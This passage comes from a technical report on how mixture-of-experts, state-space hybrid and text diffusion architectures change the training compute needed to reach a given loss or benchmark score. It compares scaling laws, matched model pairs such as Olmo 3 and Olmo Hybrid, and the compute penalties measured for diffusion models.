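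The last two columns are extrapolations, because the largest budget in the experiments was 3 × 10^20 FLOP. There is some evidence that the formula extrapolates to larger gains, though this is a separate question from larger budgets. When the team fitted it to measured gains below 6, its predictions were close to the larger gains they had held back.

### The matched pair

To test the 7× prediction, Tian and colleagues trained two models on the same trillion tokens. Ling-mini-beta has 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion are active, and the dense model has 6.1 billion. By the 6ND rule, training took about 5.1 × 10^21 FLOP for the MoE model and 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP for the dense model, about 7 times as much. Across 34 benchmarks, the MoE model averaged 45.5 and the dense model 44.0.

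| Category | Dense, 6.1 billion | MoE, 0.85 billion active |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and reasoning | 55.8 | 56.2 |
| Professional knowledge | 44.0 | 44.7 |
| Language understanding | 69.2 | 71.6 |
| Code | 36.9 | 39.8 |
| Mathematics | 32.9 | 34.7 |

The MoE model scored higher on 25 of the 34 tests. It led by 16 points on HumanEval-Plus, a programming test, but trailed by 12 on BIG-Bench Hard.

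The losses are less clear. According to the paper's introduction, the MoE model had the lower final loss, but the detailed results describe a gap of about 0.01 that the MoE model had almost closed. If its loss was 0.01 higher, the refitted dense formula implies that a dense model about 14% smaller would have matched it, and the gain would be about 6.2 instead of 7.1, still far above 1.

Both models were also trained on far more tokens per active parameter than Tian and colleagues' rules recommend, about 1,200 for the MoE model and 160 for the dense one. Efficiency leverage compares the best model of each kind at a given budget, whereas this test compares two overtrained models given equal amounts of text. The result is good evidence that a small active network with many experts can replace a dense one seven times its size when text is plentiful, but weaker evidence for a sevenfold compute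 saving between models whose size and training text are well balanced.

*Every Activation Boosted* (2025) reports that the later Ling 2.0 models confirmed the 7× gain, but it comes from the same team, so the support is not independent. Earlier designs gained less. DeepSeekMoE, with 2.8 billion of its 16 billion parameters active, performed about as well as a dense model with 7 billion, a 2.5× gain. That is close to the 2× gain Gundlach and colleagues credited to MoE in their account of progress up to 2023.

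### Constants or exponents

In Tian and colleagues' formula, a tenfold increase in compute C raises the MoE model's gain over the dense model by about 26% when 3.1% of the experts are active. The gain therefore grows roughly as C^0.10, as it would if the MoE model's scaling exponent were about 10% larger than the dense model's. The Transformer's gain over the LSTM grew faster, as C^0.39.

Other scaling laws account for experts differently. In *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) fitted 446 runs at Tencent with a formula that includes both total parameters N and active parameters N_a. Both appear in terms that shrink with the same exponent, so at any fixed ratio of active to total parameters, experts change the multipliers but not the exponent. The formula also contains a term proportional to N_a/N, which stays constant as a model grows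 at a fixed ratio.

Zhao and colleagues also found that loss rises when a model is too sparse. They held total size fixed and put the best active share of parameters at 43% for a model of 20 billion parameters and 20% for one of a trillion, or 5–9% once they allow for cost. Their result differs from Ant Group's because a sparser model of the same total size also has less compute per token, whereas Tian and colleagues held compute per token fixed and let total size grow. The Ant Group comparison is the relevant one for predicting capability from compute.

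*SMELT* (2026), from researchers at Tsinghua University, ByteDance and elsewhere, uses the compute per token F and the inactive share S:

L = E + A(1 − S)^b / F^a + K / D^c

Here E is the loss floor, and A and K are fitted constants. S appears only in a multiplier, so a sparser model gets the same percentage advantage in compute at every budget. The researchers assumed this constant advantage when they chose the formula. They fitted it only to models with inactive shares of about 85%, 95% and 97%, leaving out control models that activated every expert because these made the fit worse. The law is therefore evidence only about making a sparse model sparser, not about moving from full activation to MoE. The worse fit with the controls weakly suggests that this larger step does more than change a multiplier.

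*SMELT* also shows how hard it is to measure a small difference in exponents. It mainly studies an MoE model that runs its middle layers twice. The fitted exponent for compute was 0.250 for this design and 0.237 for an ordinary MoE model. At 10^22 FLOP, less than five times the largest run, the estimated saving for the sparsest models was 20%, with a 95% interval from 0 to 51%. Tian and colleagues' formula implies a difference in exponents only about twice as large, and the last column of the gain table extrapolates the formula to more than three thousand times their largest budget.

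A theoretical argument favours constants. Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026), in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, derived an upper bound on an MoE model's error. In simplified form it is

error ≲ N_a^(−2β/d) + N_a/n + R/n

where n is the number of training examples, β measures how smooth the target function is and d is the number of dimensions the data effectively occupies. The first two terms match the result for dense networks, with active parameters in place of total ones. R is the cost of choosing among experts and grows only with the logarithm of their number. When the routing term is small, balancing the first two gives the same exponents as for a dense model.

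Real models can do better than an upper bound suggests, and they did in Zoubeirou a Mayaki's own small tests. With 4 active experts, enlarging the pool from 16 to 64 cut the loss from 2.73 to 2.37, although the bound gets slightly worse as the pool grows. He attributes the improvement to experts specializing, which the theory leaves out.

| Study | Training tokens | How experts enter the law | Advantage of MoE as scale rises |
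|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | fixed at 130 billion | exponent of model size | shrinks |
| Ludziejewski and colleagues | chosen for each budget | exponents of size and data | grows |
| Tian and colleagues | scaled with the budget | exponent of the gain | grows slowly |
| Zhao and colleagues | 10–50 billion | multipliers and added terms | no dense comparison |
| *SMELT* | up to 215 billion | multiplier only | no dense comparison in the fit |
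| Zoubeirou a Mayaki | theory | added logarithmic term | same exponents as dense |

The token counts are a good explanation for why the later studies disagree with Clark and colleagues. Whether the gain keeps growing is less settled. If it grows as C^0.10, a forecaster who measured it at 10^20 FLOP and treated it as constant would be wrong by a factor of about 2.5 at 10^24 FLOP. The same mistake in comparing the LSTM with the Transformer would put the forecast off by a factor of more than thirty.

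Small differences in MoE design have less effect on how well compute predicts loss. Wan and colleagues trained more than 670 MoE models at budgets from 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP, and loss hardly changed when total parameters were anywhere from 18 to 25 times the active ones. The range of internal widths that kept loss within 0.1% of the best also widened as budgets rose. Every model activated 8 of its 288 experts, so the finding applies to one kind of MoE model and doesn't show the effect of changing the share of active experts.

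### DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1-405B

The best-known large-scale comparison is between DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's dense Llama 3.1-405B. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the 6ND rule gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8 × 10^25, more than 11 times as much. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, DeepSeek-V3 scored 88.5% on MMLU and 59% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 88.6% and 51% for Llama 3.1-405B.

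The models differ in much more than their experts:

- Each company collected and filtered its own training text, and better data lowers the compute needed for a given score.
- DeepSeek released its model five months later. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls 3× to 10× a year, five months account for a factor of 1.6 to 2.6. Some of that progress is the spread of MoE itself, so the factor can't simply be divided out.
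- DeepSeek-V3 saw 400 tokens per active parameter and Llama 39.
- DeepSeek used a form of attention that stores a compressed record of earlier tokens, and trained the model to predict more than one token ahead.
- The scores belong to chat models after post-training, and the two companies' post-training differed. DeepSeek drew partly on its own reasoning models.

Tian and colleagues' formula gives a rough estimate of how much of the gap the experts could explain. DeepSeek-V3 activates 8 of its 256 routed experts and one shared expert, an active share of 3.5%, with a granularity of 7. At 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the formula gives a gain of about 12, enough to explain the entire gap. If the gain stopped growing at 3 × 10^20 FLOP, the most compute the team tested, it would be about 4.8, and the other differences would have to explain the remaining factor of about 2.4. Both possibilities fit the two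 models' scores. Telling them apart would require training a dense model and an MoE model on the same data, with the same post-training, at around 10^24 FLOP.

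## State-space and hybrid models

State-space models replace the attention in a Transformer layer, whereas mixture-of-experts models keep the attention and replace the feed-forward part. A state-space model carries a running summary of the text, called a state, which stays the same size however long the text becomes. Most developers who use this approach now build hybrid models, which keep attention in a minority of their layers.

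In controlled experiments, Transformers needed roughly 1.1 to 2 times as much training compute as hybrids to reach the same loss or exam score. Errors in counting a well-documented model's FLOP are about as large, so a switch to hybrids would make forecasts only slightly less accurate. Pure state-space models are harder to forecast, because they can match a Transformer's loss and still fail at tasks that the Transformer does well.

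### From a growing cache to a fixed state

In an attention layer, each token produces three vectors (lists of numbers): a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the token's query with the key of every earlier token, uses the softmax function to turn the results into weights that add up to 1, and returns the weighted average of the values. A text of T tokens therefore needs on the order of T² comparisons. A model that is generating text also has to keep all the earlier keys and values in memory, in the KV cache.

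Dborin (2026), in *You Could Have Come Up With Kimi Delta Attention*, derives a fixed-size state by leaving out the softmax. With keys k, values v and the current query q, the output becomes

output = Σ (k_i · q) v_i = (Σ v_i k_iᵀ) q = S q

The matrix S does not depend on the query, so the layer can add each new token's term to S and then discard the key and value. Each token therefore takes the same amount of computation no matter how much text came before it.

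The drawback is that stored items can interfere with each other. Suppose each key is a pair of numbers and each value is a single number. Storing the value 3 under the key (1, 0) and the value 7 under (0, 1) gives S = (3, 7), and the query (1, 0) correctly returns 3. Storing a third value, 5, under the key (0.6, 0.8) changes S to (6, 11), and the query (1, 0) now returns 6 instead of 3.

Later designs manage the limited space better. DeltaNet first reads what S already holds under the new key and writes only the difference. Gated DeltaNet adds a factor that lets old content fade. Mamba, which Gu and Dao introduced in 2023, comes from the study of signals but has a similar structure:

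h_t = A h_{t−1} + B x_t and y_t = C h_t

Here x_t is the input, h_t the state and y_t the output. Mamba calculates B, C and the rate of forgetting from each token, so it can keep some tokens and drop others. The updates in all three designs are linear in the state, unlike an LSTM's, so a chip can combine them in groups and process a long text in parallel during training.

Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Olmo Hybrid* how much a single layer stores for a text of 32,000 tokens. An attention layer needs 128 MiB, even when groups of queries share keys and values. A sliding-window layer, which looks back only 4,096 tokens, needs 16 MiB, and a Gated DeltaNet layer needs about 1 MiB.

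The saving in training compute is smaller. In *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models*, Bae, Acun and colleagues (2026) trained models of about 1 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens, using 8,000-token windows. The Transformer took 4.5 × 10^20 FLOP and Mamba 3.7 × 10^20. The 6ND rule gives about 3.5 × 10^20 for both, so it does not capture the difference. With 32,000-token windows, the attention operations that the rule omits would make up more than half of this Transformer's compute. Their share is lower in bigger models, because widening a layer adds parameters faster than it adds attention operations.

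### Why a fixed state limits recall

Researchers test recall with lists of made-up facts. A text might pair letters (keys) with digits (values), as in "A 6 B 3 C 7", and then show "B", where the correct answer is 3. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (Koren, Ben-Kish et al., 2026) examines how trained Mamba models do this. The models represent each key as a short vector, and the vectors for different keys are almost at right angles to one another. A query therefore retrieves mostly its own value, plus a little noise from every other stored fact.

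The noise adds up, so more facts need a larger state. Koren and colleagues proved that reliable recall requires

N × D to grow in proportion to F × log V

where N × D is the size of the state, F is the number of facts and V is the number of possible tokens. Twice as many facts need twice the state. Raising the vocabulary from about a thousand tokens to about a million also only doubles the requirement, because the logarithm doubles. The proofs cover a simplified model with one layer. For the full Mamba, the theory matched the measured accuracy only after the researchers added a constant chosen to fit.

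The fixed size of a state-space model's state matters for forecasts because longer training does not increase it. A developer has to build a model with a larger state, whereas a Transformer's cache grows as the text gets longer.

*Benchmarking the Computational and Representational Efficiency of State Space Models against Transformers* (Koledoye, Unachukwu and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two earlier studies that compared Mamba with Transformers. Jelassi and colleagues found that, at 160 million parameters, Mamba needed 100 times as much training data as a Transformer to learn to copy text. Waleffe and colleagues found that, at 8 billion parameters, pure Mamba matched or beat the Transformer on standard language tasks but fell well behind on tasks that demand recall. A hybrid with attention in only 7–8% of its layers closed the gap.

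Falcon Mamba and the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 7B are public models that used nearly equal training compute but differ widely in how well they handle long texts. Both have 7 billion parameters and were trained on about 6 trillion tokens. Merrill and colleagues tested them on RULER, a benchmark for finding and using information in long texts. Falcon Mamba scored 68 and Olmo 3 scored 95 at 4,000 tokens, 24 and 84 at 16,000, and 0 and 68 at 64,000. The models were trained on different data, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap that widens with length.

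*Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) gives this bottleneck as the reason hybrids keep some full attention. According to *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026), a hybrid's recurrent layers still contribute to recall by helping to construct the query, and the attention layers then do the lookup.

### Tracking something that changes

Some recurrent designs are better than Transformers at tracking a sequence of changes, such as where the ball is as cups are swapped in a shell game, or what each variable holds as a program repeatedly swaps their values. Each swap acts on the result of the last one, so their order matters, and attention is poor at combining many ordered steps. Theorists have shown that, if a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, a Transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot solve the general problem for sequences of every length.

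Merrill and colleagues show how a version of Gated DeltaNet can swap two stored numbers. For each token, the layer multiplies its state by a matrix of the form I − 2βkkᵀ, which swaps the numbers when β = 1 and k = (1, −1)/√2. The original Gated DeltaNet uses β in place of 2β, so with the same k, its strongest update replaces both numbers with their average and loses the difference between them.

Only some state-space models are good at tracking state, though the ability is commonly attributed to the whole class. Mamba, for example, has the same theoretical limitation on state tracking as the Transformer.

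To test the theory, Merrill and colleagues trained small models on short programs. In one task, a model had to give the value of a variable, from 0 to 4, after a series of swaps. In another, it had to give one entry from a long list of zeros and ones. The third combined the two, so that a model had to follow the swaps to determine which entry to read.

- On the swaps, the Gated DeltaNet model and the hybrid stayed near 100% at every length, while the Transformer's accuracy dropped quickly. Without the factor of 2, the pure Gated DeltaNet model fell to about 22% after 128 swaps, where guessing gives 20%.
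- On the list, the Transformer and the hybrid were nearly perfect. The pure Gated DeltaNet model scored 68% with 128 entries, where guessing gives 50%.
- On the combined task, only the hybrid with the factor of 2 stayed near 100%.

These are tasks that the researchers built around the theory, and they do not show how often ordinary text requires the same skill.

### Olmo Hybrid

Merrill and colleagues then ran the largest controlled comparison. Olmo 3 7B uses sliding-window attention in three quarters of its layers and full attention in the rest. Olmo Hybrid replaces the sliding-window layers with Gated DeltaNet layers, so one full-attention layer follows every three recurrent layers. The two models have nearly the same size (7.0 billion and 6.8 billion parameters) and training settings, and each was trained on about 6 trillion tokens.

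Olmo Hybrid matched Olmo 3's loss on Common Crawl, a large collection of web text, with 35% fewer tokens, and matched its MMLU score with 49% fewer. These savings correspond to efficiency gains of 1/0.65 ≈ 1.5 times and 1/0.51 ≈ 2.0 times. The hybrid's extra parameters lower both gains by about 3%.

If loss alone determined the MMLU score, the two gains would be equal. The gain on MMLU was larger, so the hybrid answered more questions correctly than a Transformer with the same loss on web text would have. On other tests, it did worse than expected from its loss.

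| Group of tests | Olmo 3, after pretraining | Hybrid, after pretraining | Olmo 3, after mid-training | Hybrid, after mid-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.3 | 27.0 | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Code | 19.6 | 17.1 | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| Science questions | 64.0 | 67.4 | 67.3 | 70.9 |
| Other multiple choice | 71.9 | 75.5 | 78.2 | 81.3 |
| General question answering | 68.5 | 66.8 | 71.3 | 73.6 |

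After pretraining, the hybrid was behind on code and general question answering, so its compute-equivalent gain on those tests was below 1. After mid-training, a shorter stage on selected data, it led in every group of tests. This second comparison is less clean because Merrill and colleagues doubled the batch size for the hybrid, used the data mixture of the larger Olmo 3 32B and merged the results of two runs. Some of the improvement on code may come from these changes.

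The hybrid's lead was largest on long texts. When both models used the same method for extending their context, the hybrid led by 6 points on RULER at 64,000 tokens. A second method, which Merrill and colleagues expected to suit recurrent layers better, raised the lead to 14 points.

### A separate scaling law for each design

A single pair of 7-billion-parameter models cannot show whether the gain changes with scale, so Merrill and colleagues trained Transformers, pure Gated DeltaNet models and hybrids at seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters. They measured each model's loss at 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 tokens per parameter, giving 35 measurements per architecture.

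Merrill and colleagues measured the loss at five token budgets using a single long training run. They held the learning rate steady, and at each of the five points they lowered it to zero over a short stretch and measured the loss. Five budgets would normally take five runs, because developers shrink the learning rate towards zero over the length of a run. Merrill and colleagues used the same data and optimizer settings throughout and averaged the loss over 11 collections of text.

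Fitting Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to each design with all five constants free gave statistically indistinguishable exponents. Fixing both exponents at 0.22 then allowed a sharper comparison of the other constants.

| Design | Free fit: α (size) | Free fit: β (data) | Fixed exponents: A (size) | Fixed exponents: B (data), with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.252 | 0.213 | 71.8 | 94.9 (88.7–102.0) |
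| Hybrid | 0.226 | 0.219 | 70.1 | 83.7 (80.2–87.1) |

The hybrid's B is lower by 12%, and the two intervals do not overlap. Because loss falls so slowly with compute, a small difference in the constants is worth a lot of FLOP. If the designs have the same loss floor, the compute-equivalent gain is

gain = (A_T B_T / A_H B_H)^(1/0.22) ≈ 2.0

where T stands for the Transformer and H for the hybrid. The lower B supplies a factor of about 1.8. Taking the two intervals for B at their opposite ends gives anything from 1.1 to 3.0 for that factor.

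Such a gain is constant, unlike the Transformer's gain over the LSTM. Merrill and colleagues offer an explanation based on a 2023 theory by Michaud and colleagues, in which language consists of many separate skills, some much rarer than others. A model learns a skill after seeing enough examples of it, and the smooth fall in loss is the sum of many such steps. The exponent then depends on how common the skills are in the text, which is the same for every architecture. An architecture that represents more skills compactly needs fewer examples of each, which lowers B.

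Their own experiments give this explanation mixed support. At 1 billion parameters, hybrids with Gated DeltaNet beat hybrids with Mamba-2 (an improved Mamba), as the theory predicts. But Gated DeltaNet did just as well without the factor of 2, although that version had failed to track swaps, so something other than state tracking may be responsible for the gain.

Merrill and colleagues also project that the hybrid's advantage grows with model size. To reach a loss of 2.474, the lowest in the experiment, a Transformer would need 1.3 times as many tokens as a hybrid at 1 billion parameters, 1.7 times as many at 7 billion and 1.9 times as many at 70 billion. These projections do not describe realistic training runs, because the fixed-exponent constants imply that a 70-billion-parameter Transformer would reach that loss after only a few billion tokens, far less than one token per parameter.

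Merrill and colleagues also project growing savings in total compute. The growth has to come from the hybrid's lower estimated loss floor, because the freely fitted exponents combine into a compute exponent of 0.115 for the Transformer and 0.111 for the hybrid, which would slowly shrink the gain. However, they found no conclusive difference between the floors. At 10^22 FLOP they project a loss of 2.267 for the hybrid and 2.308 for the Transformer, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.14 in the hybrid's favour to 0.06 against it. With the fixed-exponent constants, that interval corresponds to a compute gain between about 0.5 and 6.

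The formulas predicted losses of 2.16 for Olmo 3 7B and 2.14 for Olmo Hybrid, both within 0.3% of the measured values. For Olmo 3 32B, they predicted 2.05, and the measured loss was 2.02. These predictions are good for an extrapolation from 1 billion parameters, but the error at 32 billion is as large as the difference between Olmo 3 7B and Olmo Hybrid. The formulas are therefore not yet accurate enough to show how the gain changes at that scale.

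### Equal compute at one billion parameters

Bae and colleagues pretrained five model designs with 4.5 × 10^20 FLOP each. They tried two kinds of hybrid. One alternates layers of Mamba-2 and attention, and the other also runs the two in parallel within some layers. They then fine-tuned each model on tasks including TriviaQA (general knowledge questions) and GovReport (summaries of long government reports).

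| Design | Loss | Average of five benchmarks | TriviaQA | GovReport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, full attention | 2.750 | 52.0 | 51.9 | 20.6 |
| Transformer, mostly sliding-window | 2.724 | 53.8 | 52.0 | 18.9 |
| Mamba-2 | 2.736 | 53.5 | 36.5 | 13.1 |
| Hybrid, alternating layers | 2.716 | 54.0 | 51.7 | 19.6 |
| Hybrid, mixed within layers | 2.709 | 54.9 | 51.0 | 20.8 |

Mamba-2 had a lower loss than the full-attention Transformer but scored 15 points lower on TriviaQA. This counts against the finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that loss corresponds to capability across architectures when the data stay the same. The finding may hold for designs with similar abilities, but here a forecast based only on loss would have ranked Mamba-2 too high. Neither hybrid had this problem.

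The table also allows a rough estimate of how much compute the hybrids save. The loss of the alternating hybrid fell by 0.019 when Bae and colleagues raised its compute from 3.7 to 4.5 × 10^20 FLOP. If the Transformers improve at a similar rate, the full-attention model would need about 1.4 times as much compute to match this hybrid, and the sliding-window model only about 1.1 times as much. To match the hybrid that mixes both within layers, they would need about 1.5 and 1.2 times as much, respectively.

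Olmo 3 is also mostly a sliding-window model, and Olmo Hybrid's gain over it was 1.5. The difference could come from the Olmo runs using nearly 600 times as much compute, from Gated DeltaNet, or from details of the training recipe. No experiment has separated these causes.

The two groups disagree about Mamba-2. In Merrill and colleagues' tests at 1 billion parameters, a hybrid with Mamba-2 did worse than the plain Transformer. Bae and colleagues cite recent findings that Mamba-2 beats Gated DeltaNet when certain parameters are randomly initialized in the right way, and they say they initialized theirs that way. If they are right, a detail of initialization can determine whether a hybrid appears better or worse than a plain Transformer.

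Bae and colleagues also studied scaling, using four model sizes from 100 million to 3 billion parameters and five compute budgets. Transformers did best at around 20 tokens per parameter, Mamba did best with larger models and less training text, and hybrids fell in between. An outsider who used the Transformer ratio to judge the balance between a hybrid's size and its training text would therefore be slightly off.

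The researchers also combined hybrids with mixture-of-experts layers. Adding experts raised the benchmark average by about 4 points for the Transformer but only 2 to 3 for Mamba-2 and the hybrids, so the gains partly overlapped. The alternating hybrid's loss was 0.015 lower than the Transformer's without experts but only 0.003 lower with them, although it used 18% less compute in both cases. Multiplying the hybrid's gain by the efficiency leverage of mixture-of-experts models could therefore overstate the combined effect. The researchers caution that their models are small and were trained on only 60 billion tokens in the main experiments.

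### Hybrids from Qwen, Moonshot and NVIDIA

Several developers now use hybrids in their main models. Alibaba's Qwen3.5, from February 2026, has 397 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active. Sci-Tech Today's *Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Drops a 397-Billion-Parameter Bomb on the Open-Weight AI Race* describes its architecture as three Gated DeltaNet layers and one attention layer, repeated 15 times. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) lists Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, among the models that keep full attention in a minority of layers. Moonshot's competitor Zhipu has apparently adopted Kimi's linear attention. According to 李 (2026), in *Kimi 和 DeepSeek，为什么出现在同一张模型架构图里？*, 34 of the 45 layers in Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash use it.

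Merrill and colleagues tested some smaller public hybrids alongside their own, all as base models. NVIDIA's Nemotron-H uses attention in 8% of its layers and Mamba-2 in the rest. Nemotron 3 Nano, also from NVIDIA, and Moonshot's Kimi Linear combine hybrid layers with a mixture of experts, and each has about 3 billion active parameters.

| Model | Design | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | HumanEval |
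|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Linear | hybrid, with experts | 1.0 × 10^23 | 50.7 | 84.9 | 72.4 |
| Olmo Hybrid 7B | hybrid | 2.6 × 10^23 | 41.7 | 74.3 | 49.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Transformer | 2.6 × 10^23 | 37.2 | 75.2 | 49.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | hybrid, with experts | 5.4 × 10^23 | 53.5 | 86.3 | 77.1 |
| Nemotron-H 8B | hybrid | 7.2 × 10^23 | 44.4 | 76.8 | 60.1 |
| Qwen 3 8B | Transformer | 1.7 × 10^24 | 50.1 | 84.2 | 71.2 |

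With about a seventeenth of the compute, Kimi Linear matched Qwen 3 8B on all three tests, including MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The hybrid layers can explain only a small part of that gap in compute. If they accounted for a factor of 2, other differences would have to account for a factor of nearly 9. Those differences include Kimi Linear's mixture-of-experts design, the training data, and the heavy overtraining of Qwen 3 8B, at about 4,500 tokens per parameter.

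Adoption by large developers is also weak evidence of a training gain, because hybrids are cheaper to run on long texts. Alibaba advertised text generation 8.6 to 19 times faster than its previous generation of models, according to Sci-Tech Today, and a developer might adopt a hybrid for such a saving even if it had no training advantage.

### MiniMax's return to full attention

The Chinese company MiniMax combined linear attention with ordinary softmax attention in its M1 model. M1 has 456 billion parameters, 45.9 billion of them active (MiniMax, 2025). For its next model, M2, the company returned to full attention in all 62 layers and pretrained on 29.2 trillion tokens, according to Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*.

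MiniMax explained why M2 uses full attention in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, published on 25 October 2025 (date from Scholak, 2025, *Trouble in LA LA Land*). In the post, Haohai Sun, M2's head of pretraining, wrote that the company was still working on more efficient forms of attention. Scholak's team was developing hybrids and took the post as a serious warning.

One reason is that standard benchmarks may miss the weaknesses of more efficient attention. When MiniMax developed its first hybrid, the usual tests were MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard, MATH and a long-context benchmark, and the hybrid looked as good as full attention on all four. Models have since saturated these tests. The company argues that attention that uses less compute always makes a model worse at something, and that finding the weakness takes better tests. Mamba-2's TriviaQA result is a small example of such a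 hidden weakness, though in a pure state-space model.

The other reasons concern running the model. LMSYS (2025), a group that works on software for serving language models, lists three from MiniMax's account:

- Linear attention is much more sensitive to rounding, and servers usually store a model's memory in low precision.
- Chat services save time by reusing stored results for text that they have already processed, and a new architecture has to support this.
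- Nobody had worked out how best to combine efficient attention with speculative decoding, in which a fast method drafts several tokens and the main model checks them.

MiniMax also tried a hybrid with sliding-window attention while training M2, and the attempt failed.

The rounding problem also affected Olmo Hybrid. Merrill and colleagues found that its scores after post-training dropped sharply unless they switched off a standard speed optimization. Switching it off roughly halved generation speed at 4,000 tokens. Storing the recurrent state in higher precision recovered similar scores, which suggests that small errors build up as the model repeatedly updates its state.

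The hybrid also kept only part of its pretraining advantage after post-training. Merrill and colleagues applied Olmo 3's post-training recipe with few changes. The resulting hybrid was 4.5 points ahead on MMLU and 13 points ahead on AlpacaEval, a test of chat answers, but 13 points behind on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and 12 behind on BIG-Bench Hard. They expect that data adapted to the hybrid would help. Until someone shows this, a gain measured on base models is a poor guide to the performance of post-trained models.

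MiniMax soon moved away from full attention, previewing a new sparse attention mechanism in May 2026. VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* linked it to the company's next model, M3. *MiniMax Goes Sparse* (2026) reports the company's claim that the mechanism makes text generation 15.6 times faster with a million-token context. DeepSeek uses a related method in its V4 models, which combines compressed tokens with sparse attention. At a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the FLOP and 10% of the cache of DeepSeek's earlier V3.2, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*.

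## Text diffusion models and tiny recursive networks

Hybrids and sparse-attention models change how a network uses earlier text, but developers still train them to predict the next token. Text diffusion models and tiny recursive networks have different training tasks. A diffusion model gets less capability from its training compute than an ordinary language model and needs several times more to reach the same loss. A tiny recursive network can get more, at least on one kind of puzzle, where a network with 7 million parameters has outscored general models more than ten thousand times its size.

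### Filling in corrupted text

A masked diffusion model, the most common kind of text diffusion model, learns by repairing damaged passages:

1. The training program picks a random share between 0 and 100%.
2. It replaces roughly that share of the tokens in a passage with a marker that means "missing".
3. The network assigns probabilities to the possible tokens at each gap, using the text on both sides.
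4. The program adjusts the parameters to make the actual tokens more probable.

A text diffusion model starts from a passage made up entirely of gaps. It fills in the positions where it is most confident, then uses the partly finished passage to fill in more. Because it can fill several gaps at once, it can be faster than a model that writes one token at a time. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites open diffusion models that generate text about 2.5 times as fast as ordinary models at similar accuracy, and commercial systems reported to be up to ten times as fast.

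Other kinds of text diffusion work differently. Uniform diffusion replaces tokens with random other tokens, so the network must also identify which tokens are wrong. Continuous diffusion adds random noise to the lists of numbers that represent the tokens. Block diffusion splits the text into short blocks, writes the blocks from left to right, and repairs the tokens inside each block together.

von Rütte, Fluri and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, give a reason to expect a training penalty. A masked model has to learn to produce text in any order, and left to right is only one of these orders, so its task is strictly harder than an ordinary model's.

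### The penalty at equal loss

Gulrajani and Hashimoto's *Likelihood-Based Diffusion Language Models* (2023) made the first careful measurement of how loss falls with training compute in text diffusion models, using a continuous diffusion model called Plaid. For each of several budgets from 10^16 to 10^19 FLOP, they trained diffusion and ordinary models of different sizes and estimated the lowest loss each kind could reach. The two curves of loss against compute had almost the same slope, but Plaid needed about 64 times as much compute to reach the same loss. On six test collections, their largest Plaid model, trained with 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, had a lower loss than the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) but a higher loss than the next GPT-2 (345 million parameters).

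*Scaling up Masked Diffusion Models on Text* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with masked diffusion and found a constant compute gap of about 16 times. Two later studies used the same range of training compute. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues, 2026) lowered the masked model's gap from 16 to 14 times by changing how the training loss weights different amounts of masking. *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt Plaid with the Transformer design, data and training compute of the newer studies.

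| Study | Kind of diffusion | Training compute (FLOP) | Compute needed, relative to an ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulrajani and Hashimoto | continuous | 10^16 to 10^19 | 64× |
| Nie and colleagues | masked | 6 × 10^18 to 10^20 | 16× |
| Sahoo and colleagues | masked | 6 × 10^18 to 10^20 | 14× |
| Sahoo and colleagues | uniform | 6 × 10^18 to 10^20 | 23× |
| Yang and colleagues | continuous | 6 × 10^18 to 10^20 | 20×, or 27× without feeding the model its own first guess |

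A penalty of 16 is a compute-equivalent gain of 1/16, so a masked model trained with 10^24 FLOP should have about the same loss as an ordinary model trained with 6 × 10^22 FLOP. The fall in the penalty for continuous diffusion from 64 to 20 shows how much these figures can depend on the experimental set-up.

The designs also differ in how they should divide compute between parameters and training text. Nie and colleagues found that their best masked models had about half as many parameters as ordinary models with the same budget, and so trained on more text. Von Rütte and colleagues instead found that diffusion models did best with more parameters and less text than published rules for ordinary models suggest. Unlike Nie and colleagues, they tuned the batch size at every scale, and they used different data.

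### What a diffusion model's loss measures

All the penalties in the table compare two kinds of score. Researchers calculate an ordinary model's loss directly from the probabilities it gives to each next token. For a diffusion model, they usually calculate an upper bound on the loss. For masked diffusion, this bound equals the average loss over every order in which the model could fill in the text.

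Suppose a masked model has to produce the two-token phrase "New York". If it fills in "New" first, it gives "New" a probability of 10% and then "York" 50%, for a loss of −ln(0.10 × 0.50) ≈ 3.0. If it fills in "York" first, it gives "York" 2% and then "New" 90%, for a loss of −ln(0.02 × 0.90) ≈ 4.0. The bound averages the two losses to 3.5. But a model that starts where it is most confident would start with "New", so 3.0 describes its actual behaviour better.

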